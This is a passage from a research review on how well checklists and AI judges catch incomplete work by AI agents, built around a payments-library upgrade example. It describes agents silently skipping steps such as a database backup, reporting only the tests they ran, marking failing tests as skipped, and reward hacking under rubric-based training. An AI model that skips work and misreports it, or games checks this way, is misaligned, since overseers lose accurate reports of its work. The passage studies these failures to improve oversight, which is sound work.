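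Reference responses of known quality are also hard to find. Dhole and Agichtein tested whether checklists preferred physicians' responses to deliberately bad ones, which a model had written to satisfy the checklist for an unrelated conversation. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test, even the expert checklists preferred the physicians' responses only about 60% of the time. The supposedly bad responses weren't very bad. When Skalnes and colleagues applied the same method to eight models, the larger models' responses lost only about 10% of the expert items they had passed, and no model's responses lost more than 37%.

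### Editing an output and grading it again

Skalnes and colleagues propose a more direct test, called interventional transfer. They edit a response so that it passes or fails one of two checklists, then measure how its score changes on the other. If the two checklists test the same things, the scores should move together.

This experiment used the same 105 HealthBench conversations and the same three generators (Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Opus-5) as the matching experiments. The conversations cover seven themes equally and exclude the benchmark's hardest set. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the responses and made the edits, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge.

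For edits that make a response pass one checklist, the measure of transfer to the other is

$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{items passed after the edit} - \text{items passed before}}{\text{items failed before}}$$

For edits that make it fail, the measure is

$$Q^{-} = \frac{\text{items failed after the edit} - \text{items failed before}}{\text{items passed before}}$$

All the counts are for the checklist that the editor did not target. The researchers add up the counts for all 105 conversations before dividing, so longer checklists have more influence. Both measures are net figures, so a $Q^{+}$ of zero could mean that no item changed, or that the edit fixed some items and broke as many others.

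| Edit to the response | Effect on the other checklist | Average length after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fail every expert item | 40% to 65% of passed generated items lost | 62% of the original |
| Fail every generated item | 55% to 70% of passed expert items lost | 42% |
| Pass every generated item | 11% of failed expert items gained for Opus-5, no significant gain for the others | 146% |
| Pass every expert item | Significant gain for Qwen3.8-27B only | 123% |

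The ranges in the first two rows probably include the margins of error, because the generators differed by at most about 10 points. Deepseek-V4-Flash's checklists lost the most points when a response failed the expert items, so they were the best of the three at detecting damage. Opus-5's checklists were the best target for improvement. They beat Qwen3.8-27B's on that measure by 11 points (95% interval: 4 to 17), although the two models' score correlations were statistically indistinguishable.

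Making a response worse on one checklist therefore carried over to the other much more than improving it did. Skalnes and colleagues found the same pattern with most other models' responses, but not with those of Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. They suggest that passed items have more in common across the two checklists than failed ones. On the similarity scale from 0 to 9, generated items that the response had passed scored about 4.5 when compared with the closest expert item, and those it had failed scored about 3.5.

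The size of the edits is probably another reason. To fail every expert item, GPT-5.6-Terra cut the average response to 62% of its length. Removing that much text at random would also make a response fail many items on any reasonable checklist. A fair baseline would be to delete the same amount of text without targeting either list and count the lost items. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 40% to 65% reflects shared requirements.

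A checklist can also do well on the damage test while omitting something important. Suppose an agent skips the database backup without saying so and adds no changelog entry, but satisfies everything else on both payments checklists. It passes four of the six expert items and seven of the eight generated ones.

To make the run fail the expert checklist, an editor would restore version 4 of the library, remove the tests and the report of failures, and break the public interface. G1 to G4 would then fail. If the other answers stay the same, the run loses four of the seven generated items it had passed, or 57%, which is within the range that Skalnes and colleagues report. To make the original run pass the generated checklist, the editor only has to add a changelog entry. This fixes neither of the two expert items that the run failed, so $Q^{+}$ is zero. The omitted backup does not affect the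 57% loss, but it is the main reason $Q^{+}$ is zero.

Generated checklists may still help in training, despite the weak results for improvement. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on refined checklists and report gains on HealthBench's hard set, including 12.5 points for completeness as scored with the physicians' items. Their checklists were processed much more, and a small model has more obvious faults to correct than GPT-5.6-Terra. A generated checklist may be a useful target until the outputs meet the basic requirements. After that, more of the remaining faults may be ones the checklist doesn't cover.

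### How often does a single failure go unnoticed?

Making a response fail an entire checklist is a drastic change. Skalnes and colleagues also used the single-item edits from their redundancy test to count how often an edit changed no results on the other checklist.

When the edit made a response fail a generated item it had passed, no verdict on the physicians' items changed in 47% to 57% of cases, depending on the generator. When the edit made a response pass a generated item it had failed, none changed in 82% to 87% of cases. So for most of the faults that the generated checklists found in these responses, correcting the fault did not change any verdict on the physicians' items.

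The closest published test of missed detection takes a response that fails one expert item and grades it with the generated checklist. Results on generated items changed more often in this test than results on expert items did in the reverse test, so fewer than 57% of expert failures left the generated checklist's results completely unchanged.

That figure probably understates how often a real failure goes undetected. Any change in a generated item counts as movement, including the accidental changes that also affect the redundancy test. And one changed item out of 20 lowers the score by only 5 points, which might not change the verdict.

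The test also starts with requirements that GPT-5.6-Terra had already met. The requirements it missed are more relevant because they are real omissions. For those, the researchers edited the response to pass the expert item and checked whether any generated item changed from fail to pass. If none did, the generated checklist had not been penalizing the omission. Generated items changed less often after these edits than after edits that removed something the response had done, so the generated checklists were less sensitive to the model's actual omissions than to the ones the researchers created.

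## How does a checklist error let skipped work pass?

Grading catches a skipped step if an item covers the step and the judge answers no to that item. If no item covers it, the output can lose points only by accident. Let $c$ be the chance that an item covers the skipped requirement and $d$ the chance that the judge then fails that item. Let $e$ be the chance that some other item fails by accident when none covers the requirement. Then

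$$P(\text{caught}) = cd + (1-c)e$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0. With a $c$ of 0.538, the highest recall in *RubricBench*, grading would catch 48% of skipped requirements. With a $c$ of 0.263, TICK's recall in the same comparison, it would catch 24%. Both percentages are illustrative calculations. The table also covers a judge that never passes a skipped step it is asked about ($d = 1$) and a 10% chance of an accidental failure ($e = 0.1$).

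| Coverage $c$ | $d = 0.9$, $e = 0$ | $d = 1$, $e = 0$ | $d = 0.9$, $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.538 | 48% | 54% | 53% |
| 0.263 | 24% | 26% | 31% |

A perfect judge adds only 3 to 5 points, because it can check only the items on the checklist it receives. Raising the checklist's coverage from 0.263 to 0.538 adds about 25 points.

Accidental failures are less useful than the last column suggests. Suppose the judge wrongly fails "the code is clean" (G5) in a tenth of all runs. It then flags a tenth of the runs that skipped the backup (R2), the same rate as for runs that made one, and nobody reading the grades would think of the backup. A failure on a related item is more useful. For example, an agent that never ran the tests can't report which ones failed, so an item about reporting may reveal that the tests were skipped. No other item depends on the backup in this way, and the finished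 upgrade looks the same without it.

The formula also averages over many checklists, but a single checklist either covers a requirement or doesn't. If a company grades 1,000 upgrades with G1 to G8, which don't cover the backup, it will miss every skipped backup.

### Why the real chance may be lower

Recall weights every requirement on the expert's list equally, but the share of skips a judge catches depends on how well the checklist covers the requirements that agents skip. Suppose a task has five obvious requirements and five obscure ones. A generated checklist covers each obvious requirement with probability 0.9, and agents skip it in 1% of runs. For each obscure requirement, the figures are 0.2 and 10%. Ten of every eleven skips then involve an obscure requirement, so coverage of the skipped requirements is only 0.26, and a judge with $d = 0.9$ catches 24% of skips. Using the average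 coverage of all ten requirements, 0.55, would give an estimate of about half.

This pattern is plausible when similar models write the checklist and do the work, since both may fail to infer the same requirement from the instruction. The Qwen Team (2026) points out in *The Verification Horizon* that people also often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. The company in the payments example might not realise that it wanted a list of undone steps (R6) until a report had concealed one.

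Checklists could also include skipped requirements more often than average. For example, agents may skip the full test suite because it is slow, even though the instruction requires it and a checklist writer would easily include it.

The formula leaves out how often agents skip a step, and the checklist can affect that. An agent that sees the checklist, or learns from rewards based on it, gains nothing by doing a step the checklist omits, and if that step takes time, the agent does better by skipping it.

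*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training a model on checklists for medical and science questions. Judges using the checklists preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and on items that check whether something is present, but its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. This happened even when a strong judge supplied the rewards, so a weak judge can't be the whole explanation. The study covers written answers and its evidence on the cause is correlational, so it doesn't show that agents learn to skip unlisted steps.

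### A failed item may not fail the run

Suppose an agent skips the backup but satisfies all eight generated items, for a score of 8/8. The company then adds a ninth item, "The agent backed up the database before the upgrade", and the judge correctly answers no. The score is now 8/9, or 89%. If the company accepts any run that scores above 80%, it will still accept this one, even though the checklist now covers the backup.

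Weighting the items helps, but perhaps less than expected. If the backup, the library version (G1) and the public interface (G4) each have a weight of 5, the tests (G3) have a weight of 3, and the other five items have a weight of 1 each, the run still scores 18/23, or 78%. A more reliable solution is a gate, a rule that fails any run that fails a designated item.

When every checklist item has equal weight, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a plain, correct one, because the two minor items together outweigh correctness.

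Aich and colleagues measure how cheaply an output can fail something important. Their failure score retention is the largest share of the score that an output can keep after failing exactly one core item and satisfying everything else. If $C$ is the set of core items and $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$,

$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i \in C}\left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

Retention is the share of the full score an output keeps if it fails only the core item with the lowest weight. The nine-item payments checklist has equal weights, so its retention is 8/9, or 0.89, as long as at least one item is core. Across 60 checklists written by human experts, mean retention was 0.950, so an output could fail that core item and keep 95% of its score on average. This is the worst case on each list, and most core failures would lower the score more.

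The length of the lists probably accounts for much of this. A list of 20 equally weighted items has a retention of exactly 0.95, however important the items are. The experts had mainly spread the points over many items. They hadn't put most of the points on trivia, since core items had an average of 83.5% of the weight on their lists.

On 10 of the 48 lists where a comparison was possible, items with higher weights tended to be the ones that a panel considered less essential. The panel was five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, and an item counted as core if at least three of them called it essential. The panel could be wrong, so the people who set the weights may have been right in some of these cases. The formula also ignores gates, so a checklist that has them could be safer than its retention suggests.

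### Items that pass although the work is missing

A checklist item can cover a requirement and still accept an output that doesn't meet it. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a user who asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet of monthly figures. The checklist requires each total to equal the sum of its row. One attempt uses formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. Both pass, but the pasted totals will be wrong once somebody changes a monthly figure. The checklist item looks sufficient until one compares the two attempts.

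The same could happen with "the dependency file names version 5" (G2). An agent could change the version number in that file without installing the new library, and a judge that saw only the code change would probably pass G1 as well.

Skipped work can also pass when one checklist item combines several requirements. Under a loose matching rule, G3 ("The agent ran tests and reported the failures") covers both the full test run (R3) and the report of every failure (R4), so recall counts both as found. But an agent that ran only a tenth of the suite will probably still get a yes on G3, so $c$ is 1 for R3 while $d$ is close to 0. Since $d$ depends on the item's wording as well as on the judge, combining a loose recall figure with a $d$ of 0.9 will overestimate how much skipped work the grading catches.

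Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training newly credited an item that three stronger judges all rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each error happened, and the researchers grouped the descriptions.

| What the judge did | Share of wrongly credited items |
|---|---|
| Accepted one part of an item that required several different things | 32.9% |
| Accepted fewer examples or elements than the item required | About 3% |
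| Treated unstated content as if it were there | 34.6% |
| Accepted something related, or merely on the same topic | 29.4% |

The weaker of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The stronger judge made fewer errors of each type but still made some of every type. Each type's share of the errors doesn't show how often judges wrongly pass bundled items, because the number of bundled items on the lists isn't given.

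Crediting unstated content is especially risky when judging agents' reports. If a report says "upgrade completed safely", a generous judge may infer that the agent made a backup. Even if the report says "I backed up the database", a judge that reads only that claim can't tell whether the agent did so, lied or was mistaken. A checklist item that names the evidence, such as "The command log shows a completed backup before the first change to the library", is harder to satisfy with a claim alone.

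### How well do judges check agents' work?

RuVerBench, built by Peng and colleagues, provides evidence on whether 0.9 is a realistic value for $d$. It tests how accurately judges answer checklist items about long outputs. Each of its 2,458 cases has an output, one item, and an answer that people agreed on. Of these cases, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern the records of coding agents. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the coding records average 49,400 and include failed attempts, repairs and tool output.

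The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages how often a judge passes items that the output satisfies and how often it fails items that the output doesn't satisfy. The best judge for research reports was Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, at 94.7%, and the best for coding agents was GPT-5.4, at 89.4%. Individual human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5%, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

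Only the judge's accuracy on unsatisfied items corresponds to $d$. A balanced accuracy of 89.4% could mean a $d$ of 1, or a $d$ of 0.79 if the judge passes every satisfied item. With a $d$ of 0.79, the two coverage figures from the start of the section would give detection rates of about 42% and 21%.

The direction of a judge's errors therefore matters more here than its overall score. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and sometimes treated optional steps as required. Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and occasionally overlooked missing steps. The ranking depends on the type of work, since GPT-5.4 was one of the more lenient judges on research reports.

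Several ordinary grading choices can also lower accuracy. When the researchers put four or five items about a coding record into one prompt, every judge they tested did worse, often by ten points or more. A prompt that counted an item as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied raised the score of one small model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points on coding records but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Repeating a judgment and taking the majority answer helped, and most of the gain came within three to five votes.

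RuVerBench probably gives a favourable estimate of $d$, because it excludes bundled items and items that the available evidence couldn't settle. The judges date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But accuracy alone wouldn't let a judge answer items like G3 and G7 reliably.

### When the record leaves out the action

A judge can also miss skipped work because the software that prepares its input leaves out what the agent did. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found this fault in their own pipeline, which converted records of agents' runs into text but copied only the messages, not the structured fields in which agents call tools. Of the 60 steps the judges had to assess, 53 were blank. The files still matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints), because a match shows only that a file hasn't changed since its hash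 was recorded.

Xia and colleagues restored the missing calls and had five judges reassess the 60 steps, half of which the benchmark labels as wrong and half as correct. The table shows how many steps a judge flagged as wrong in both of two attempts when the text ended at that step.

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged, calls missing | Wrong steps flagged, calls restored | Correct steps flagged, calls missing | Correct steps flagged, calls restored |
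|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

Each judge flagged at most seven more wrong steps than correct ones when the calls were missing, and between 10 and 18 more when they were restored. Without the calls, three of the judges flagged more than 20 of the 30 wrong steps but also between 15 and 23 of the 30 correct ones, so their high counts were not evidence of good detection.

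The judges could also answer that they couldn't decide. Claude Opus 5 did so at least once for every blank step, which hinted that something was wrong with the input. A grader limited to yes or no would not have had that option.

### Checks that run in only one direction

Xia and colleagues also had two programs that checked the judges' input. One requirement was a one-to-one match between tool calls and tool results. Both programs checked that every call had a result, but neither checked that every result had a call. When the researchers inserted a result that belonged to no call, both programs accepted it. Different writers had produced the programs separately, but from the same written plan.

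This was the only one of 34 test faults that both programs accepted, so the second program was useful, but two checkers can still miss the same fault.

The payments example has a similar problem, because checking that everything in a report is true can't reveal what the report leaves out. If a judge only confirms that each test result in the agent's report matches the log, an agent that ran 50 of 500 tests and reported all 50 results accurately will pass. To find the other 450, the judge has to go through the test suite and look for a result for each test.

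A check is also of little use if the process continues after it fails. In one test, the program that built the judges' input omitted a tool call and exited with an error, but the later steps still ran and passed on the faulty text. Xia and colleagues then constructed 19 faults and added controls one at a time. Stopping whenever a step failed dealt with 11 faults, checking that files hadn't changed dealt with four more, and matching in both directions dealt with another three. The last fault was an outdated script that never ran. A company has the same problem if it records "backup: no" on a checklist and then deploys the upgrade automatically.

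### Programs instead of judges

When a task has a precise result, a model can write a program that checks the work. This removes the judge's inconsistency, but the program can still omit a requirement. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write such programs for 222 tasks and ran them on 4,993 solutions that the models hadn't seen. The table shows four of the strongest models. The benchmark has 2,629 "ordinary errors", which are unfinished, incomplete or slightly wrong solutions.

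| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Ordinary errors wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 144 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 390 (15%) |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 311 (12%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 35 (1%) |

The researchers created 999 of the ordinary errors by removing a required argument, action or change. These errors are the closest to skipped work, but Yin and colleagues report no separate acceptance rate for them.

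The low acceptance rates for errors also make the programs look better than they are, because many programs reject everything. In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs failed every solution they received, including the valid ones. If the same share of GPT-6 Astra's programs in the table did this, the rest wrongly accepted about 8% of the ordinary errors they received, compared with 5% for all its programs together. A program that rejects everything catches all skipped work, but its verdicts are uninformative, and people would soon ignore them. Reports of detection rates should therefore also give the false alarm rate.

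In one task, a user wanted to change the location in a profile and keep the name and email address unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8's program checked the new location but didn't adequately check the other two fields, and it accepted 12 of 18 invalid solutions. Kimi K3's program checked all three fields and accepted two. A payments checklist without the item on the public interface (G4) would have a similar gap, because it would test the requested change but not what had to stay the same.

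Programs can also reject valid solutions. For a credit-card task, GPT-6 Astra left a permitted lookup tool off its list of allowed tools, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model's own trial solution hadn't used that tool, and the trial never passed anyway. In other cases, models tested their programs only on solutions that fitted the same mistaken assumption, so the tests passed and the error remained.

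Human-built benchmarks can have this error too. Yin and colleagues excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. If the payments company's checker did this, an agent could mark every failing test as "skip" and get a perfect result.

### Reviewers inside agent systems

Some systems check the work before the agent hands it over. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and controls when it stops. The comparison used seven coding models and tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

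The agents seldom checked their work without being told to. Only 6% to 14% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognizable check before its next edit or the end of the run. Agents that do check may check the wrong thing. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 confirmed that its output files existed and had the right number of rows, but overlooked a requirement about the direction of links in a graph. After the researchers added a general instruction to verify the result, the model went back to that requirement, corrected the file and passed.

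The most consistent gains came from a separate model, the critic, which started with a fresh context, ran its own checks and reported the problems it found for the agent to fix. Across the tests, the critic worked either from the task alone or also from the agent's claims, and saw either only the changes or the full record of the run. The table gives the average gain in tasks solved, in percentage points.

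| What the critic worked from | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with the changes | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Task and agent's claims, with the changes | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Task, with the full record | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Task and agent's claims, with the full record | 8.4 | 6.1 |

Working from the task alone gave better results in three of the four comparisons. That fits the idea that an agent's account of its work draws attention away from what it didn't do, but the differences are only one to two points, and results varied widely between models. The study also measured how many tasks were solved rather than how many skipped steps were found. A critic that derives its requirements from the same instruction as the agent can still omit the same requirements.

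Some systems have a model add explicit checklist items as the agent's work accumulates. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a prompt for this, under which each item should state an observable action by the agent. "Before changing the library, the agent backs up the database" would fit. But the prompt also includes existing items that nearly every run triggered, labeled as too broad because they can't distinguish one run from another. As with *DRACO*'s prompt, a checklist written this way could omit the backup because nearly every agent makes one.

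### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have removed items from a checklist and counted how much skipped work then passed. Aich and colleagues deleted items from expert lists, but they measured how the deletions changed the lists' quality signals and didn't grade any work. Skalnes and colleagues came closer by editing single items, but they studied medical answers and compared two complete checklists.

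The experiment would need tasks with a carefully checked expert list and a full record of each run. For every complete run, researchers would have to run the task again with the agent skipping one required step, since deleting the step from the record could leave signs that a real skip wouldn't. The final report would mention the omission in half of these second runs and not in the other half.

A judge would then grade both versions with the expert list. The share of skips it catches is $d$, and the share of complete runs in which it fails the same item is the false alarm rate. If the judge answers each item in a separate prompt, the researchers can simulate removing an item by ignoring its answer, without more grading. The remaining items that fail in the incomplete run but pass in the complete one give $e$. To estimate a detection rate near 50% to within five points, the researchers would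 need about 385 independent skips.

Deleting expert items at random would not reproduce the omissions that models make. Researchers should therefore also check the same runs against model-generated checklists, recording whether each checklist covers each requirement under a stated matching rule. They could then compare the observed detection rate with the formula's prediction. A rate well below the prediction would suggest that the checklists omit the steps whose absence is hardest to notice by other means.

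Planted skips also can't show which steps agents skip on their own. To find out, researchers would need many ordinary runs, with people checking every requirement by hand. Another source of test cases is the procedure that Tkachenko and colleagues use to improve their checklists. A model writes a response intended to satisfy every item on the current list, and a reviewer notes what is still missing. Not every gap is an omission, and their prompt warns against adding steps that matter only for the approach the response took. When a gap is real, the response is an example of incomplete work that the checklist would probably pass.

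The last part of the experiment would show the checklist to some agents and not to others. If the agents that see it more often skip the steps it omits, a detection rate measured on agents that never saw it would overstate the rate during training.

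## Can the errors be found without an expert's checklist?

Some errors can be found without an expert's checklist. Comparing the instruction with the generated checklist reveals stated requirements that no item covers, and a panel of models can flag items that look inessential. Missing requirements that the instruction only implies are much harder to find. Models that look for faults can also raise many false alarms, and the company in the payments example would have no engineer's list to check the reported faults against, since it would use that list for grading if it had one.

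### Asking a model to name the faults

The simplest detector is a language model that reads the instruction, the checklist and the definitions of RIFT's faults, then reports the faults it finds. Aich and colleagues reprint a prompt for this, with short examples of sound and faulty checklists. The model has to justify each label and quote the faulty part of the checklist.

Qi and colleagues compared a model's labels with people's on 50 checklists. The last column of the table is calculated, not taken from their study. It gives the F1 of a detector that flags every checklist, assuming each fault was as common in the 50 checklists as in RIFT's counts for human-written and generated checklists combined.

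| Fault | F1 of the model | F1 from flagging every list |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Missing criteria | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Redundant | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Ungrounded | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Hackable | 0.00 | Unknown |

The F1 of 0.86 for subjective wording is barely better than flagging every list would score, because about three quarters of the lists have that fault. The model beat that baseline by the most on redundancy and did worse than it on ungrounded items. The F1 of 0 means that the model didn't correctly flag any list as easy to game. This fault usually lies in the list as a whole, so there may be no single sentence to quote. The 50 lists may also have included very few examples.

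The result for missing criteria is moderately encouraging. A detector this good might notice the missing backup (R2). But its F1 doesn't show how well it would find missing requirements that come from experience, such as the statement of undone steps (R6), because RIFT's annotators counted a criterion as missing only if they could derive it from the instruction.

### Judge agreement and the spread of scores

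Qi and colleagues also tried signals that come from grading outputs with the checklist, such as how well judges agree and how much the scores vary. Each signal needs a cutoff, below which the checklist counts as faulty. The researchers chose the cutoffs using the same 50 checklists they tested the signals on, so the signals would probably do worse on new checklists.

Agreement between judges falls when an item is vague, when they read a bundled item in different ways, or when they lack evidence and have to guess. It can't reveal an omission, because judges don't rate missing items. If the command log were hard to read, deleting the backup item might raise agreement. Invented and duplicated items also go undetected if they are clearly worded.

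The spread of scores shows whether a checklist separates outputs from each other. If a share $p$ of outputs satisfies an item, the variance of the answers to that item is

$$p(1-p)$$

The variance of an item's pass/fail results is zero when every output passes and largest, at 0.25, when half of them do. It can be used to identify items that are too easy to be useful for ranking. But suppose that half of all agents add a changelog entry and 99 in 100 make a backup. The invented changelog item (G6) then has a variance of 0.25 and the backup item about 0.01, so the changelog item looks 25 times as valuable if we judge by variance alone.

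Duplicate items also score well on this measure because they increase the spread. The sum of an item and its exact copy has four times the item's variance, while the sum of two unrelated items with equal variance has only twice the variance of either one. A low spread is also ambiguous, since the list may be too easy or the outputs equally good.

### Having a panel vote on each item

Aich and colleagues try to judge the checklist before anyone grades with it. One of their signals is the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975 for checking the content of tests. Each member of a panel decides whether an item is essential to the task. If $n_e$ of $N$ panelists say that it is, then

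$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential and −1 if nobody does. With four votes out of five, it is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6, and with one vote it is −0.6.

GPT-5.5 writes profiles of five panelists from the instruction, then plays the role of each. For a review of emergency heart care, the panelists were a medical director, a paramedic who reviews cases, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor.

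Suppose such a panel votes on the engineer's checklist. R1, R2, R3 and R5 each get five votes, R4 gets four, and R6 gets three. The ratios are then 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and their average is 0.80. Forgetting the backup would have lowered the average only to 0.76, and forgetting R6 would have raised it to 0.92. The average is calculated only from the items on the list, so it is a poor test of what the list leaves out.

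The ratio is better suited to finding invented items. If only one panelist calls the changelog entry essential, it scores −0.6. A valid requirement that only one specialist recognizes can score just as low, so a low ratio is a reason to examine an item, not to remove it automatically.

Another signal, representativeness, is meant to catch omissions. The simulated experts propose objectives for the task and give each one a weight. The researchers then compare those weights, $W$, with the share of the checklist's score that goes to each objective, $A$:

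$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD}(W \,\|\, A)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Say the payments upgrade has five equally important objectives, and a checklist divides its points equally between four of them and ignores the backup. Representativeness is then 0.89. Missing an entire objective lowers the score by only 0.11, and doesn't lower it at all if the simulated experts never thought of that objective.

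The main experiment uses 17 signals. They include the share of items that are core to the task, the share that are irrelevant to it, how similar the items are to each other, and the number of items.

### Damaging good checklists on purpose

Aich and colleagues made 720 damaged copies of 60 expert checklists to test whether these signals can identify a fault. Half of the originals came from Terminal-Bench and half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Each copy had one of eight kinds of fault. The fault affected half of the items in 480 copies, and a quarter or three quarters of the items in the other 240, which were based on 15 of the originals.

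A program deleted items to create omissions. For the other faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote, merged or duplicated the chosen items. To make an item over-strict, for example, it added a demand for one exact format or method. To make an item easy to game, it replaced the real test with a superficial one, such as checking for a keyword. GPT-5.5 then scored every original and every copy.

The table shows the clearest change for seven of the faults when half of the items were affected. The effect size is Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

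| Fault | Clearest change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to game | Lower average content validity ratio | −2.83 |
| Over-strict | Lower average content validity ratio | −2.04 |
| Misaligned with the task | Lower average content validity ratio | −1.85 |
| Bundled | 3.9 fewer items | −2.47 |
| Omitted | 7.3 fewer items | −2.30 |
| Duplicated | 7.3 more items | +2.30 |
| Ungrounded | Slightly lower relevance | −0.32 |

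The large effects for bundled, omitted and duplicated items are much less useful in practice, because there is no original list to compare against. A drop of 7.3 items is obvious to anyone who has the original, but a company that receives a list of seven items can't tell from the number that it should have had 15. The only significant signal of omissions that doesn't depend on counting items is representativeness, with an effect size of −0.38. Representativeness fell by as much for over-strict items and for those that are easy to game, so a low value wouldn't show which fault the list has.

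The content validity ratio is more promising because it depends less on the original. If we pick a damaged list and a clean one at random, possibly for different tasks, the damaged one has the lower average ratio about 82% to 87% of the time for the three faults at the top of the table. But half the items in a damaged list are bad, and a single bad item would change the average much less. If one item in a list of 15 went from five "essential" votes to none, the average would fall by only 0.13. Reading the ratios one by one is a better way to find a single bad item.

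### The classifier and the frontier model

Aich and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to identify the fault from the changes in all 17 signals. They tested it on checklists for tasks it hadn't seen in training. It identified the right fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight faults. It mostly confused subjective items with ungrounded ones, or misaligned items with over-strict ones. When the researchers treated each pair as a single fault, accuracy rose to 89.4%.

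In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 was given the instruction and the checklist and asked to name the fault or answer "none". The 540 lists were the 60 originals and 480 copies with half their items damaged, and it was right for 56.7% of them. It never identified ungrounded items, although 60 lists had them, and it called about a third of all the lists misaligned. It recognized only 18% of the originals as sound.

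The comparison favors the classifier, which was given each list's changes from the clean original and only had to classify damaged lists. Opus was not given the changes and also had to recognize undamaged lists. On the damaged lists alone, Opus was right about 61% of the time, which narrows the gap from 18 points to about 14. The remaining gap may well come from the classifier's access to the changes, since item counts alone reveal a good deal about omissions and duplicates.

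The 18% is still a practical problem, because a company with 100 sound checklists would get warnings about 82 of them, and its staff would soon stop reading the warnings. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, though, because expert lists have faults too.

Real checklists also rarely have just one kind of fault. The generated payments checklist has seven kinds in eight items. The signals for different faults can offset each other. For example, a list with both duplicates and omissions may have a normal length because the extra items make up for the missing ones.

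All of these results depend on a simulated panel. When three other models replaced GPT-5.5 as the scorer, the average content validity ratio fell by similar amounts for the three faults that affect it most, so the effect is not specific to one model. This check can't establish whether human specialists would vote the same way.

### Why merging items raises average relevance

Bundling items makes a checklist worse, but it improved one of the quality signals, with an effect size of +1.50. The signal is weighted relevance. Each simulated expert rates how well every item fits every objective, and the ratings are averaged and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $R_{ij}$ is the rating of item $i$ for objective $j$, $W_j$ is the objective's weight, and there are $M$ items, then

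$$\text{weighted relevance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j W_j R_{ij}$$

Suppose the payments task has only two objectives, testing the upgrade and reporting the failures, each with a weight of 0.5. R3 (the agent ran the full test suite) fits the first perfectly and is unrelated to the second, so its relevance is 0.5. R4 (the agent reported every failing test) fits only the second and also scores 0.5, so the average relevance is 0.5. Merging them into "The agent ran the full test suite and reported every failing test" gives a single item that fits both objectives, which raises the average to 1.

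The coverage has not changed. Average relevance rose because the same total is now divided by one item instead of two. Relevance also kept rising as Aich and colleagues merged more items.

Merging can also hide a bad item. "The project uses version 5 of the payments library and has a changelog entry" would probably get a high relevance rating for its first half, although nobody asked for a changelog entry. Using average relevance to choose between checklists, or to train a checklist generator, would reward such items.

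Adding up the relevance scores instead of averaging them would remove the gain in the first example, since the total is 1 before and after the merger. But the total rises with every relevant item added, even a duplicate. Splitting bundled items before calculating relevance is safer.

### A model can agree with itself and be wrong

Researchers sometimes check whether an evaluation is consistent by repeating it with slightly different prompts. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested how informative this kind of consistency is. Its framework, GER-Eval, had five models score texts using criteria written by people and criteria written by models. The criteria were broad qualities such as coherence and relevance, not requirements for a single task.

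The table shows results for GPT-4o with the human-written criteria. The second column is the correlation between GPT-4o's scores when the prompt includes examples and its scores when it doesn't. The last two columns are correlations between GPT-4o's scores and people's scores.

| Type of text | GPT-4o with itself | With people, no examples | With people, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual dialogue | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
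| Answers to instructions | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
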